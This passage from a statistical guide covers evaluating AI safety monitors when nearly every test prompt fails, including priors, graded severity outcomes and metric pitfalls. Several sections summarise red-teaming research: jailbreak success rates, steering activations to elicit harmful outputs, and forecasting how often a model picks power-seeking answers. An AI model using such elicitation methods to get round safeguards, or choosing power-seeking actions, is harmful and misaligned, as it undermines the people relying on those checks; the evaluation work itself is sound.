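|---|---|
| Beta(2, 2) | 88% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 79% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 70% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 56% |

It also helps to simulate test results from the prior before looking at the real ones. With the centred flag and a prior standard deviation of 10 for the intercept, about 29% of simulated 100-prompt tests contain only failures, and another 29% contain none. With a standard deviation of 2.5, each figure is about 2%. With uniform priors on the two failure rates, the probability that every case fails is 1 in 1,701. A prior that looks vague on the log-odds scale can therefore amount to a strong prediction about outcomes. *Weak Informativity and the Information in One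 Prior Relative to Another* (2012) describes the extreme case, in which widening the prior on one coefficient without limit leaves only two possible results. For the intercept, either every case fails or none does.

Rainey recommends judging a prior by such implications before computing the posterior, and objects to choosing a prior because its posterior looks reasonable. This rule is especially important with single-class data because an analyst could get almost any slope by adjusting the prior.

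The difference in failure rates is worth reporting along with the slope because the data clearly determine the difference. Under the uniform priors, the difference (flagged minus unflagged) has a 95% prior interval of −78 to +78 percentage points. After the all-failure set, the interval is about −2.5 to +15. With 10,000 failures and 8,000 flags, it would be about −0.03 to +0.17. The slope's standard deviation falls from 2.56 to 1.83 with the first 100 prompts, but only to 1.81 with 10,000.

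### Adding knowledge from earlier studies

A Bayesian model is most useful when the prior contains evidence from elsewhere. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's 72 runs, their monitor had an estimated slope of 4.9 (standard error about 0.9). A developer testing the same monitor on similar tasks could use these numbers as a prior. If every new case failed, the posterior for the slope would still be about 4.9 ± 0.9, and the developer should attribute that estimate to the earlier runs.

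The earlier slope can still tighten other estimates. All 20 unflagged prompts failed, which gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 86.1% on their failure rate, or odds of 6.2. If the odds of failure are exactly 135 times as high for flagged prompts, the lower bound on their failure rate is 99.9%. The 80 flagged failures alone give a lower bound of 96.3%.

The prior can also be placed on the false positive rate, so that the all-failure set helps estimate the slope. Suppose an earlier study flagged 10 of 200 safe prompts. Combining this with 80 flags in 100 failures gives a slope of about 4.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4. This requires the earlier safe prompts to resemble those the new system would receive.

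How much weight to give earlier results depends on the quantity. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) predicts a system's success rate on a benchmark from public results elsewhere and a few new outcomes:

predicted rate = (2m + s) / (2 + n)

Here m is the rate that the public results suggest, and s is the number of successes in n new trials. The public results count as only two trials. If we count failures instead of successes, the formula gives a failure rate of 98.2% after 100 failures in 100 prompts if m is 10%, and 99.8% if m is 90%. So a prior worth two cases hardly changes the estimate of a single rate after 100 prompts. The uniform priors behind the 79% are also worth two cases each, but they determine the result of that comparison.

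### Borrowing slopes from other systems

A hierarchical model estimates many groups together and lets each borrow from the others. For a predictor tested on several AI systems, the slope of system j could follow

b_j ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

where μ is the average slope and τ is the standard deviation of slopes between systems. Systems with both outcomes determine μ and τ. A system with only failures contributes almost nothing to them, and its own slope estimate is close to μ with an uncertainty of at least τ.

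Suppose eight systems with mixed outcomes have an average slope of 2 and τ is 1. If we ignore the uncertainty in τ and within each system, the 95% range for a ninth system's slope is about −0.1 to 4.1. With unlimited other systems, the range would be 0.04 to 3.96, or odds ratios from about 1 to 52. With only two or three other systems, τ is poorly known, so its prior becomes important.

Tak and Morris proved that when at least one group in their model has both outcomes, only such groups determine whether the posterior is proper, so one can drop the single-outcome groups when checking. With flat priors on the coefficients, the mixed groups alone must differ enough in their predictor values to determine every coefficient.

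Recent hierarchical models of AI evaluations mostly pool success rates rather than predictor slopes. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) pools partially across test items, so the estimate for an item with few responses also uses data from the other items. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives each prompt its own success probability, drawn from a shared distribution, and applies the same idea to prompt templates. Such models could use data from other prompt families to estimate a new family's failure rate, but to estimate its slope this way, they would also need the predictor's scores and some groups with both outcomes.

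*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) comes closer to this problem. It fits one statistical model to a leaderboard of nine benchmarks, with effects for the AI model, the benchmark, the task and the scaffold (the software that turns a model into an agent). AI models and scaffolds that appear on several benchmarks link the results. The paper warns that hierarchical priors can produce estimates for weakly supported comparisons but "cannot supply empirical identification" between unlinked parts of the data. Estimating the slope for a single-class group poses a similar problem.

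Repeated runs don't add groups to borrow information from, just as they don't add cases when estimating a failure rate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, where treating all 400 runs as independent makes the standard error about a third of what it should be.

Borrowing also requires exchangeability, which means that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect one system's slope to be higher or lower than another's. This is doubtful when one system fails every case and the others don't. An attack that defeats the system every time may also fool the predictor, which would make the true slope lower than in the other systems. Selection can also break the assumption, for example if testers kept only prompts that had already beaten both the system and its monitor.

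The 1964 election shows how this can happen. Gelman, Hill and Vehtari suggest a hierarchical model in which the coefficient for Black voters changes gradually between elections. But they point out that Goldwater opposed the Civil Rights Act, so he could be expected to do unusually badly with these voters. Borrowing from 1960 and 1968 alone would pull the 1964 estimate towards those less extreme years. They propose adding information about each election, such as the candidates' positions on racial issues. A safety model could similarly include the type of attack, provided that some mixed groups faced the same type.

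*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted separate and partially pooled models to five laboratory tasks and chose a pooled one by cross-validation, which compares how well models predict omitted cases. That comparison can show whether pooling improves predictions across the tasks as a whole. It can't check the slope that an all-failure group borrows from the others, because every slope fits such a group equally well. The analyst can test borrowing by leaving out each system with mixed outcomes in turn and predicting its slope from the others, but must assume that the result extends to a system whose cases all had the same outcome.

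*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) uses similarities between tasks to improve precision. Its intervals remain valid even if the tasks are dissimilar, because each task has its own true labels. Labels that are all the same can't provide this protection for a slope.

### Is an explicit prior more candid?

Supporters of explicit priors can argue that every finite slope from single-class data depends on an assumption, and that stating the prior lets readers see and dispute it. Firth's penalty builds the assumption into a default, where readers may overlook it. Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, found that the corresponding Jeffreys prior often adds too much information, giving narrower intervals than even highly sceptical priors. Prior knowledge can also help when comparing models. *Statistical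 Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that bootstrapping missed a true difference between two models in a simulated example with three question-answering tasks, and recommends a hierarchical model that includes prior information about the tasks.

The objection is that a reader who sees "79% probability that flagged prompts fail more often" will probably assume that the test compared flags with outcomes. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues anticipated a similar complaint, that a method which always gives an estimate could create a false sense of security. They reply that analysts can also fit the model by maximum likelihood, and that separation is real information that a prior helps them use. The second point is right for the 1964 survey, but when every case failed, the data contain no information about the slope.

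Some AI evaluation researchers don't want to specify priors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) considers a fully Bayesian version of its statistical toolkit but keeps to frequentist methods. Its bigger concern is evaluations that report no uncertainty at all.

Using an explicit prior is more transparent only if the write-up lets readers separate the prior from the data. In the running example, that means reporting that the probability was 50% before the test and 79% after it, and that any other 80 flags would also have given 79%.

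## Replace the yes/no outcome with a graded one

Grading the outcomes can provide some of the missing information that a prior would have to assume. Even if all 100 prompts produced a failure, some failures may have been worse than others, or more likely to happen again. The tester records a severity score, a probability, a count or a time for each case instead of a 1 or 0, then compares the values for flagged and unflagged prompts.

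### Four ways to grade an outcome

| Graded outcome | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Judged severity | How harmful the response is | A judge with a fine enough scale |
| Probability of the failing response | How likely the model is to produce a particular harmful output | Access to the model's token probabilities |
| Failures in repeated runs | How often the same prompt leads to a failure | Many runs per prompt |
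| Attempts or time until the first failure | How soon a failure occurs | Many runs or a long task, and a rule for stopping |

Some judges allow few distinct scores among failures. The judge for StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, gives each response one of five scores from 0 to 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as harmful if it scores at least 0.75, so failures can score only 0.75 or 1. For other behaviours, the paper uses a judge with a scale from 0 to 100 and a cut at 50, so scores can differ far more among failures.

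The probability of a response can be computed without a judge. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. This takes a single pass through the model. But a harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one wording understates the probability of a failure.

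### What a yes/no cut discards

Suppose severity has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a response counts as a failure if its severity is above a cut c. One severity score has a Fisher information of 1/σ² about μ. If the tester records only whether the score was above c, the probability of a failure is

p = Φ(z), where z = (μ − c)/σ

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small increase in μ raises p at a rate of φ(z)/σ, where φ is the normal density. A yes/no outcome has an information of 1/(p(1 − p)) about p. To convert this into information about μ, multiply it by the square of the rate:

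information in the yes/no outcome = φ(z)² / (σ² p(1 − p))

Dividing by 1/σ² gives the share of the information that the cut retains:

share retained = φ(z)² / (p(1 − p))

At a failure rate of 50%, z is 0 and the share is 2/π, or 64%. It falls quickly as the failure rate approaches 100%, and by symmetry it falls in the same way towards 0%:

| Failure rate | Share retained | Yes/no outcomes worth one severity score |
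|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 34% | 2.9 |
| 95% | 22% | 4.5 |
| 98% | 12% | 8.4 |
| 99% | 7% | 14 |
| 99.9% | 1.1% | 88 |

At a 99% failure rate, 100 yes/no outcomes give about as much information about average severity as seven graded scores. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020) found the same pattern in models of disease prevalence, where converting outcomes to yes/no lost the most information at prevalences near 0% and 100%.

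Medical researchers often reduce numerical outcomes to yes/no ones. Erik (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, describes working with the statisticians Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell on a study of 21,435 randomized trials. Trials with yes/no outcomes had more patients on average than trials with numerical ones, but also larger standard errors and fewer significant results. The two groups of trials addressed different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reducing an outcome to yes/no.

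A cut can occasionally help. In the comments on Erik's post, a reader describes two groups with almost the same mean, one with twice the standard deviation of the other. About 31% of the narrower group and 40% of the wider one fall below a cut placed half a unit under the mean, a difference that 443 people per group would usually detect. Comparing the means would take about 39 million per group. *Model-Assisted Bayesian Estimators of Transparent Population Level Summary Measures for Ordinal Outcomes* (2025) also found a few simulated trials in which one particular cut had the most power, but notes that researchers could not have known in advance which one.

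### Severity in the running example

Suppose a judge scores the responses in the all-failure set from 0 to 100, and any score above 50 is a failure. The 80 flagged prompts have an average severity of 83 and the 20 unflagged ones 68, with a standard deviation of 15 in each group. The difference is 15 points, and its standard error is

15 × √(1/80 + 1/20) = 3.75

The 95% interval runs from about 7.6 to 22.4 points. Unlike the penalized odds ratio of 3.9, this result passes the shuffling check. If the tester assigns the 80 flags at random, the difference in severity will usually be within about 4 points of zero.

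A developer may still want to know how often each group would be safe. The distributional approach estimates this from the mean and standard deviation instead of counting cases. Sauzet, Ofuya and Peacock (2015), in *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed*, illustrate it with the birthweights of 1,477 babies. Smokers' babies weighed 184 grams less on average. If birthweights are normally distributed, this implies that the share of babies under 2,500 grams was 2.5 percentage points higher among smokers, with a standard error of 0.4 points. Counting the underweight babies, without assuming normality, would have given a standard error of about 1 point, and reducing that to 0.4 would have taken more than five times as many babies.

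In the running example, the cut of 50 is 2.2 standard deviations below the flagged mean and 1.2 below the unflagged mean. If the scores are normally distributed, 1.4% of flagged prompts and 11.5% of unflagged prompts would fall below the cut and count as safe. The odds of failure are 9.2 times as high for flagged prompts as for unflagged ones. Accounting only for sampling error, the approximate 95% intervals for the safe share are 0.5% to 3.4% of flagged prompts and 5% to 23% of unflagged prompts.

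Related methods can adjust for other variables, such as the type of request. *A distributional approach to obtain adjusted comparisons of proportions* applies the distributional approach after a linear regression, and *Using marginal standardisation to estimate relative risk without dichotomising continuous outcomes* converts linear-model results into relative risks. *Improving analysis practice of continuous adverse event outcomes in randomised controlled trials* (Chis Ster, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) proposes using the distributional approach routinely to monitor harm in drug trials, where researchers often reduce laboratory measurements to "normal" or "abnormal".

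### How much depends on the tail

The birthweight data included babies on both sides of 2,500 grams. In single-class data, every score lies on the same side of the cut, so the safe share is always an extrapolation. Other distributions with the same means and standard deviations give different answers:

| Assumed distribution of severity | Flagged prompts safe | Unflagged prompts safe | Odds ratio | Chance that all 100 fail |
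|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.4% | 11.5% | 9.2 | 2.8% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.6% | 6.5% | 4.3 | 7.3% |
| Beta, limited to 0–100 | 4.0% | 13.0% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| Gamma, starting at 50 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 100% |

The last column compares each assumption with the test result. The normal distribution predicts about 3.4 safe cases among the 100 prompts, but the test had none. It also puts 13% of flagged prompts above 100, the top of the scale. The beta distribution stays within the scale but makes the observed result even less likely. The gamma distribution fits the absence of safe cases best, but it rules out safe behaviour, so it gives no odds ratio.

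Even the direction of the difference in safe shares depends on the assumption, made in all four rows, that both groups have the same standard deviation. If it were 20 for flagged prompts and 9 for unflagged ones, the normal distribution would imply safe shares of 4.9% and 2.3%. Flagged prompts would then be safe more often, even though their responses would be more severe on average.

Sauzet and colleagues found that the choice of distribution could change a conclusion in real data. They compared rates of premature birth between first-time mothers and other mothers, 1,730 in total. A normal distribution fitted to transformed data gave a difference of 1.9 percentage points, with an interval that excluded zero. A distribution with a parameter for skewness gave a difference of 1.0 percentage point, with an interval that included zero.

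A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. Sauzet and colleagues applied the normal method to very skewed simulated data. In the middle half of the scenarios, nominal 95% intervals for the difference in proportions contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time with 50 cases per group. With 500 per group, they contained it 48% to 83% of the time, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong value.

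The difference in mean severity is therefore the firmer result, and any safe shares belong beside it with several assumed distributions.

### Counting failures in repeated runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a failure in one run and a safe response in the next. Suppose a test has 80 flagged prompts that each fail in 99.5% of runs and 20 unflagged prompts that each fail in 97%. With one run per prompt, there is a 36% chance that all 100 prompts fail. With 100 runs per prompt, we would expect about 40 safe responses in the 8,000 flagged runs and 60 in the 2,000 unflagged runs. The odds of failure are about 6.2 times as high for flagged prompts, and estimating this ratio requires no assumption about the tail of a severity scale.

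Repeated runs don't add independent prompts, so the standard error should come from the variation between the 100 prompts, only 20 of which are unflagged.

A set of prompts with no failures in a single run can still contain prompts with very different probabilities of failure. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

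Such extensive sampling takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, then sample from the altered model. Each harmful response gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A response that is 100 times as likely under the altered model counts as one hundredth of a failure. The sum of the weights, divided by the number of samples, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure probability. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's parameters.

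These probabilities depend on a request's exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and the probability of a harmful response often changed by orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.0002 to 0.45. A predictor that uses only the topic of a request could not predict such differences.

The definition of failure also affects the counts. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran about 90 prompts 100 times each on four models. On every model, fewer prompts avoided failure entirely than in a test with three runs per prompt. But Broadwater counted a response as a failure unless it was labelled safe and coherent. GPT-OSS-20B failed about 8% of the time, mostly by producing gibberish. Gemma 3N E4B produced almost no gibberish, but 14% of its responses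 were non-refusals. A predictor of harmful content might work well on one model's failures but not the other's.

The repeats should use the settings planned for deployment, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Raising the temperature to get a better mixture of failures and passes means testing a different system. In Broadwater's tests, GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8, while the other three models' rates changed little.

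### Attempts until the first failure

A tester can run each prompt until the first failure and record the number of attempts, instead of running every prompt a fixed number of times. If attempts are independent and each fails with probability p, the average number of attempts is 1/p.

Some prompts will reach the attempt limit without a failure. Their waiting times are censored, meaning the tester knows only that they exceed the limit. Suppose one prompt fails on attempt 4, another on attempt 30, and a third not at all in 100 attempts. Dropping the third prompt gives an average wait of 17 attempts, and treating it as a failure on attempt 100 gives 45. Both are too low. If p is the probability of failure on each attempt, the third prompt should contribute to the likelihood the probability of no failures in 100 attempts, (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. If all three prompts share the same p, its estimate is two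 failures in 134 attempts, which gives an average wait of 67.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, use censored waiting times to calibrate a predictor that gives each prompt a lower bound on the number of attempts before the first unsafe response. They adjust the bounds using separate prompts so that they hold for, for example, about 90% of new prompts. The guarantee allows attempts to depend on one another, as when an attacker adapts each message to the last reply. But the tester must set the maximum number of attempts for each prompt before seeing any responses, because adding attempts to prompts that looked promising would bias the result.

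The guarantee holds even if the underlying predictor is poor. A predictor that ignored the prompt and always gave the same low number could satisfy it, so reaching 90% is not evidence that the predictor separates risky prompts from safe ones. Testing that requires comparing the waiting times of prompts with high and low scores. If every prompt reaches the limit, all the waiting times are censored and the data again have only one class.

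When every case failed, the tester can count the attempts until the first safe response. For agents, the tester can also count the steps before a violation. If every run ended in a violation, no case is censored, but a failure that takes more steps is not necessarily less likely.

### Forecasting failures from queries that did not fail

Graded outcomes are useful in a no-failure set only if differences among safe cases reveal something about failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that they do. The researchers measured elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour. They asked whether the highest values in a small test set could predict the highest value among many more queries.

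For 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a language model generate 100,000 queries each that sought instructions. To save computation, most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful output or of a keyword in it. They converted each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ, plotted against ψ, is often close to a straight line when ψ is high. Jones and colleagues fitted that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it. If the line holds, −log p for the riskiest query in n shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 0.1% and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1%, the forecast is 4.6% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

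The forecasts covered up to 90,000 queries and were based on test sets of 100 to 1,000. Overall, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. For misuse, the figure was 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. The method underestimated the true value, the more dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the probabilities, not just the highest, underestimated it 72% of the time.

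Jones and colleagues also tested the method on sets with no failures. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, using many system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model). They kept test sets in which the probability of the misaligned answer never exceeded 50%, then forecast how often it would exceed 50% in a larger set. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the log-normal method. The two methods used the same probabilities and differed only in how they modelled the tail.

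These results support using elicitation probabilities as an outcome, but they concern the risk across a set of queries, so they don't show that a safety predictor can identify which queries are risky. Testing that would require comparing the predictor's scores with the elicitation probabilities query by query. The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which would not hold if an attacker changed tactics.

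### Signals during the response

The model's token scores can also provide a graded outcome at each step of a response. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate a margin at each step, which is the average score of words typical of compliance minus that of words typical of refusals. They tested four models and three kinds of jailbreak, with 60 harmful requests for each combination. The average margin over the first five tokens separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.77. The time at which refusal words first outscored compliance words gave an AUROC of 0.78, where they treated responses in which this never happened as censored.

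If every attack succeeds, the raw margin can still show which responses came closest to a refusal. Park and colleagues' main summary would be useless in that case, because it measures how far the average for successful attacks lies from the average for all attacks, and the two averages would be equal.

A margin is a poor choice of outcome if the safety predictor uses the same token scores. The margin and the predictor could then correlate because they share an input, even if neither is closely related to the harm in the finished response.

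### Is severity the same question as failure?

A predictor that ranks failures well by severity may still be bad at predicting which cases will fail. Suppose a predictor scores how dangerous a request's topic is. Among requests that a model answers, the most dangerous topics may produce the most severe responses, so the predictor would do well on a test set where every case failed. But the model may also refuse requests on those topics most often, in which case higher scores would go with fewer failures on a mixed test set.

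The usual defence of a graded outcome is that severity and failure lie on one scale, and a case counts as a failure when its severity passes a threshold. That assumption is plausible when a judge rates how much private data an agent exposed. It is doubtful when one process determines whether the model refuses and another determines how harmful its answer is. Erik makes a similar distinction for trials in which many patients have no seizures or migraines. If two processes may be at work, it can make sense to analyse the share of patients with no attacks separately from the number of attacks among the rest. When every case failed, only the second kind of analysis is possible, which here means analysing how severe the failures are.

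Failure counts and waiting times largely avoid this objection because they measure the original failure over repeated trials under the same conditions. They are better outcomes to use than severity where the budget allows. Severity is still useful if the developer wants to catch the worst failures first.

Selection can weaken the comparison further. Suppose average severity is 60 for flagged prompts and 45 for unflagged ones, with a standard deviation of 15 in each group, and the tester keeps only responses above 50. If severity is normally distributed in each group, the averages become 66.4 and 60.3, so the 15-point difference shrinks to about 6. A truncated regression, which models the missing low scores, can correct for this if the assumed distribution is right.

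### Ceilings and noise in the judge's scores

If many responses get the highest possible score, the judge can't show how they differ. A Tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin, treats those scores as censored:

observed score = min(100, a + b·x + error)

A Tobit model assumes that the error is normally distributed. A score below 100 contributes its normal density to the likelihood, and a score of 100 contributes the probability that the underlying severity is 100 or higher. For example, if underlying severity averages 95 for flagged prompts and 80 for unflagged ones, with a standard deviation of 15, then 37% of flagged and 9% of unflagged responses score 100. The observed averages are 91.2 and 79.4, a difference of 11.8 instead of 15. The model can recover the difference of 15 if the normal assumption holds.

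A graded outcome can't help if every response scores 100, because the likelihood of the slope is as flat as in a logistic regression on the all-failure set. A scale with only a few levels, like StrongREJECT's, is better suited to an ordinal regression, which requires only the order of the scores.

Random errors by the judge make the difference in means less precise without biasing it, but they widen the tails of the scores. Suppose the judge's scores for the same response vary with a standard deviation of 10. In the running example, the standard deviation of true severity is then √(15² − 10²), or 11.2, instead of 15. Based on true severity, the safe shares estimated from a normal distribution fall from 1.4% and 11.5% to 0.16% and 5.4%. Scoring a sample of responses several times is enough to estimate this noise.

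Errors that depend on the prompt are more serious. If a judge gives higher severity scores to long technical answers, and the predictor tends to flag technical prompts, responses to flagged prompts will look more severe even if they aren't. Having people rate a sample of responses without seeing the flags can reveal this bias.

### Naming the fallback in advance

If a tester chooses a graded outcome only after every case has failed, they can try several. If the predictor is useless and they try five independent outcomes, there is a 23% chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05. Moving the pass/fail cutoff until some cases pass and others fail creates the same problem. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* warns that picking the cutoff with the most convincing result exaggerates the difference between groups and makes the confidence interval too narrow.

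The switch itself does not cause this bias. If the flags have nothing to do with severity, they still have nothing to do with it in a test where every case happens to fail. A comparison chosen in advance therefore keeps its normal false alarm rate, as long as the decision to switch depends only on the outcomes and not on how they relate to the flags. For the running example, a plan written before the test could specify:

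- Trigger: fewer than ten failures or fewer than ten safe cases.
- Fallback: 50 further runs of every prompt at the deployment settings, comparing the average failure rates of flagged and unflagged prompts.
- If fewer than ten prompts then show both outcomes: severity from a named judge with a fixed scoring guide, analysed with a Tobit model if more than 10% of scores are at the maximum.
- Reporting: the original yes/no table first, then every graded outcome measured, whatever the result.

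The exact numbers matter less than fixing them before the test. If there was no plan beforehand, someone who can't see the flags can still choose the graded outcome from the scores alone, for example by rejecting a judge that gave nearly every response the same score. The report should then include the fact that the outcome was chosen after the test, along with the results for the alternatives.

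## Choose metrics that saturation does not inflate

With yes/no outcomes, several common metrics are perfect for any predictor when every case failed, and zero or undefined when none did. Adding a few cases with the missing outcome makes every metric computable, but some metrics stay close to perfect even for a useless predictor.

### The running example under common metrics

Every flagged prompt in the all-failure set failed, so precision is 100% at every threshold. Average precision combines the precision at all thresholds. The documentation page scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* defines it as

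AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and sensitivity at the nth threshold. If every Pₙ is 1, the sum is just the total rise in sensitivity, which is also 1. A random score therefore has an average precision of 1 on these data, and so does a good score turned upside down.

AUROC needs pairs of a failure and a safe case, and this set has none.

Accuracy is the share of cases where the flag matches the outcome. F1 combines precision and sensitivity:

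F1 = 2 × flagged failures / (2 × flagged failures + flagged safe cases + unflagged failures)

Both are highest for a rule that flags everything. The table compares the running example with the trivial rule that scores best on each set. A dash means that the formula divides zero by zero. The dashes follow the list of undefined cases for each metric in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026).

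| Metric | All failed, 80 flagged | All failed, 100 flagged | None failed, 80 flagged | None failed, 0 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 100% | – | – |
| False positive rate | – | – | 80% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 0% | – |
| F1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Average precision | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| AUROC | – | – | – | – |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | – | 0 | – |

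Cohen's kappa measures how much the flags agree with the outcomes beyond what their totals would produce by chance. Any other choice of 80 prompts would also have given a kappa of 0, so that value is not evidence that the flags are worthless. F1 has a similar problem on the no-failure set, where it is 0 whether the predictor flags one safe prompt or all 100.

Only the first two rows are worth reporting, with the exact intervals given earlier. HiveTrace's *Methodology* describes a similar rule for a leaderboard of AI guardrails. The leaderboard reports F1 by default, but it reports the miss rate and sensitivity for data sets with only unsafe items, and the false positive rate and its complement for data sets with only safe items. It doesn't publish confidence intervals or sample sizes, so HiveTrace warns that small differences in rank may mean nothing.

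### What software returns

Until late 2024, scikit-learn's AUROC function stopped with an error if the data had only one class. According to the release notes in scikit-learn's *Version 1.6* (2024), it now returns "not a number" (NaN) and issues a warning.

The documentation page for average precision doesn't cover the case with no failures, but the code in scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking* does. The function warns that it found no positive class and sets sensitivity to 1 at every threshold. Precision is 0 at every threshold, so the result is 0.0. The related functions behave differently:

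| Function | Every case failed | No case failed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | NaN, with a warning | NaN, with a warning |
| Average precision | 1.0, no warning | 0.0, with a warning |
| ROC curve | False positive rates are NaN, with a warning | Sensitivities are NaN, with a warning |
| Detection error tradeoff curve | Error | Error |

The 1.0 is the most misleading result because it is a perfect score and comes without a warning. The 0.0 can also mislead if a script averages it with results from other test sets. NaN is safer because it makes an ordinary average NaN too, although some averaging functions skip missing values.

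Other software makes similar choices. When there are no failures, the R package yardstick warns that "results will be meaningless" (test file *prob average precision*). Scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) added a setting for what its Cohen's kappa function returns when kappa is undefined. Someone comparing two reports should therefore check which version and settings produced a 0 or a missing value.

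### When 196 of 200 prompts fail

Suppose a test has 200 prompts, of which 196 fail and 4 are safe. Every metric in the table above now has a value. Rank the prompts from the highest risk score to the lowest, and suppose the four safe ones come after 45, 150, 165 and 190 of the failures. There are 196 × 4 = 784 pairs of a failure and a safe case. The failure has the higher score in 45 + 150 + 165 + 190 = 550 of them, so the AUROC is 0.70. The table compares this ranking with three others:

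| Ranking | AUROC | Average precision, failures as positives | Average precision, safe cases as positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The example | 0.70 | 0.990 | 0.073 |
| Random (average) | 0.50 | 0.980 | 0.044 |
| Perfectly wrong | 0 | 0.923 | 0.013 |

With failures as positives, a random score has an average precision of 0.98. Even a ranking that puts all four safe cases at the top, and so orders every pair of a safe case and a failure incorrectly, gets 0.92. Its precision is 1/5 at the first failure but rises to 100/104 by the hundredth, and most of the average comes from the later failures.

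This floor is a general property of precision and recall. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, showed that no predictor can reach certain combinations of the two, and that the size of this unreachable region depends only on the balance of the classes. When nearly every case is a failure, the region covers most of the plot, so all scores, from the worst possible predictor's to a perfect one's, fall between 0.92 and 1.

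Accuracy and F1 have the same weakness. Suppose the threshold is set so that the predictor flags 75% of the failures and one of the four safe prompts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (196) | 147 | 49 |
| Safe cases (4) | 1 | 3 |

The example predictor has an accuracy of 75% and an F1 of 0.85, while a rule that flags everything has an accuracy of 98% and an F1 of 0.99. Baygin and colleagues describe the reverse situation, in which 1% of cases are positive and a rule that never predicts a positive is 99% accurate. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and the share of safe cases left unflagged, is 50% for both rules and 75% for the example predictor.

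### How little four safe cases can show

AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so a random score still averages 0.5 when 98% of cases fail, although pooling tasks with different failure rates can still inflate it. With only four safe cases, AUROC is very imprecise. By a common approximation, the AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.11 and a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.92. A random score would reach 0.70 or more about 9% of the time.

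Adding failures would hardly reduce the standard error, which would still be 0.11 with unlimited failures and the same four safe cases. With 20 safe cases and the original 196 failures, it would be about 0.05.

Many evaluators bootstrap their intervals instead. When four of 200 prompts are safe cases, a resample has a (196/200)²⁰⁰, or 1.8%, chance of leaving out all four. With only one safe case, the chance is 37%. A resample with no safe cases gives an AUROC of NaN and an average precision of 1.0. If evaluators drop the NaNs, the AUROC interval excludes the least informative resamples, while the values of 1.0 stay unnoticed in the interval for average precision.

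A stratified bootstrap resamples the failures and the safe cases separately, so both outcomes always appear and the metric can always be calculated. But it can't add variety to the safe cases. Four safe cases allow only 35 different resamples. With only one, every resample contains it, and the interval reflects only the variation among failures. If 70% of 199 failures scored above a single safe case, the stratified bootstrap would give a standard error of about 0.03. The approximation used above gives 0.22 because it accounts for the fact that a different safe case could easily have scored much higher or lower.

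### Treating safe behaviour as the positive class

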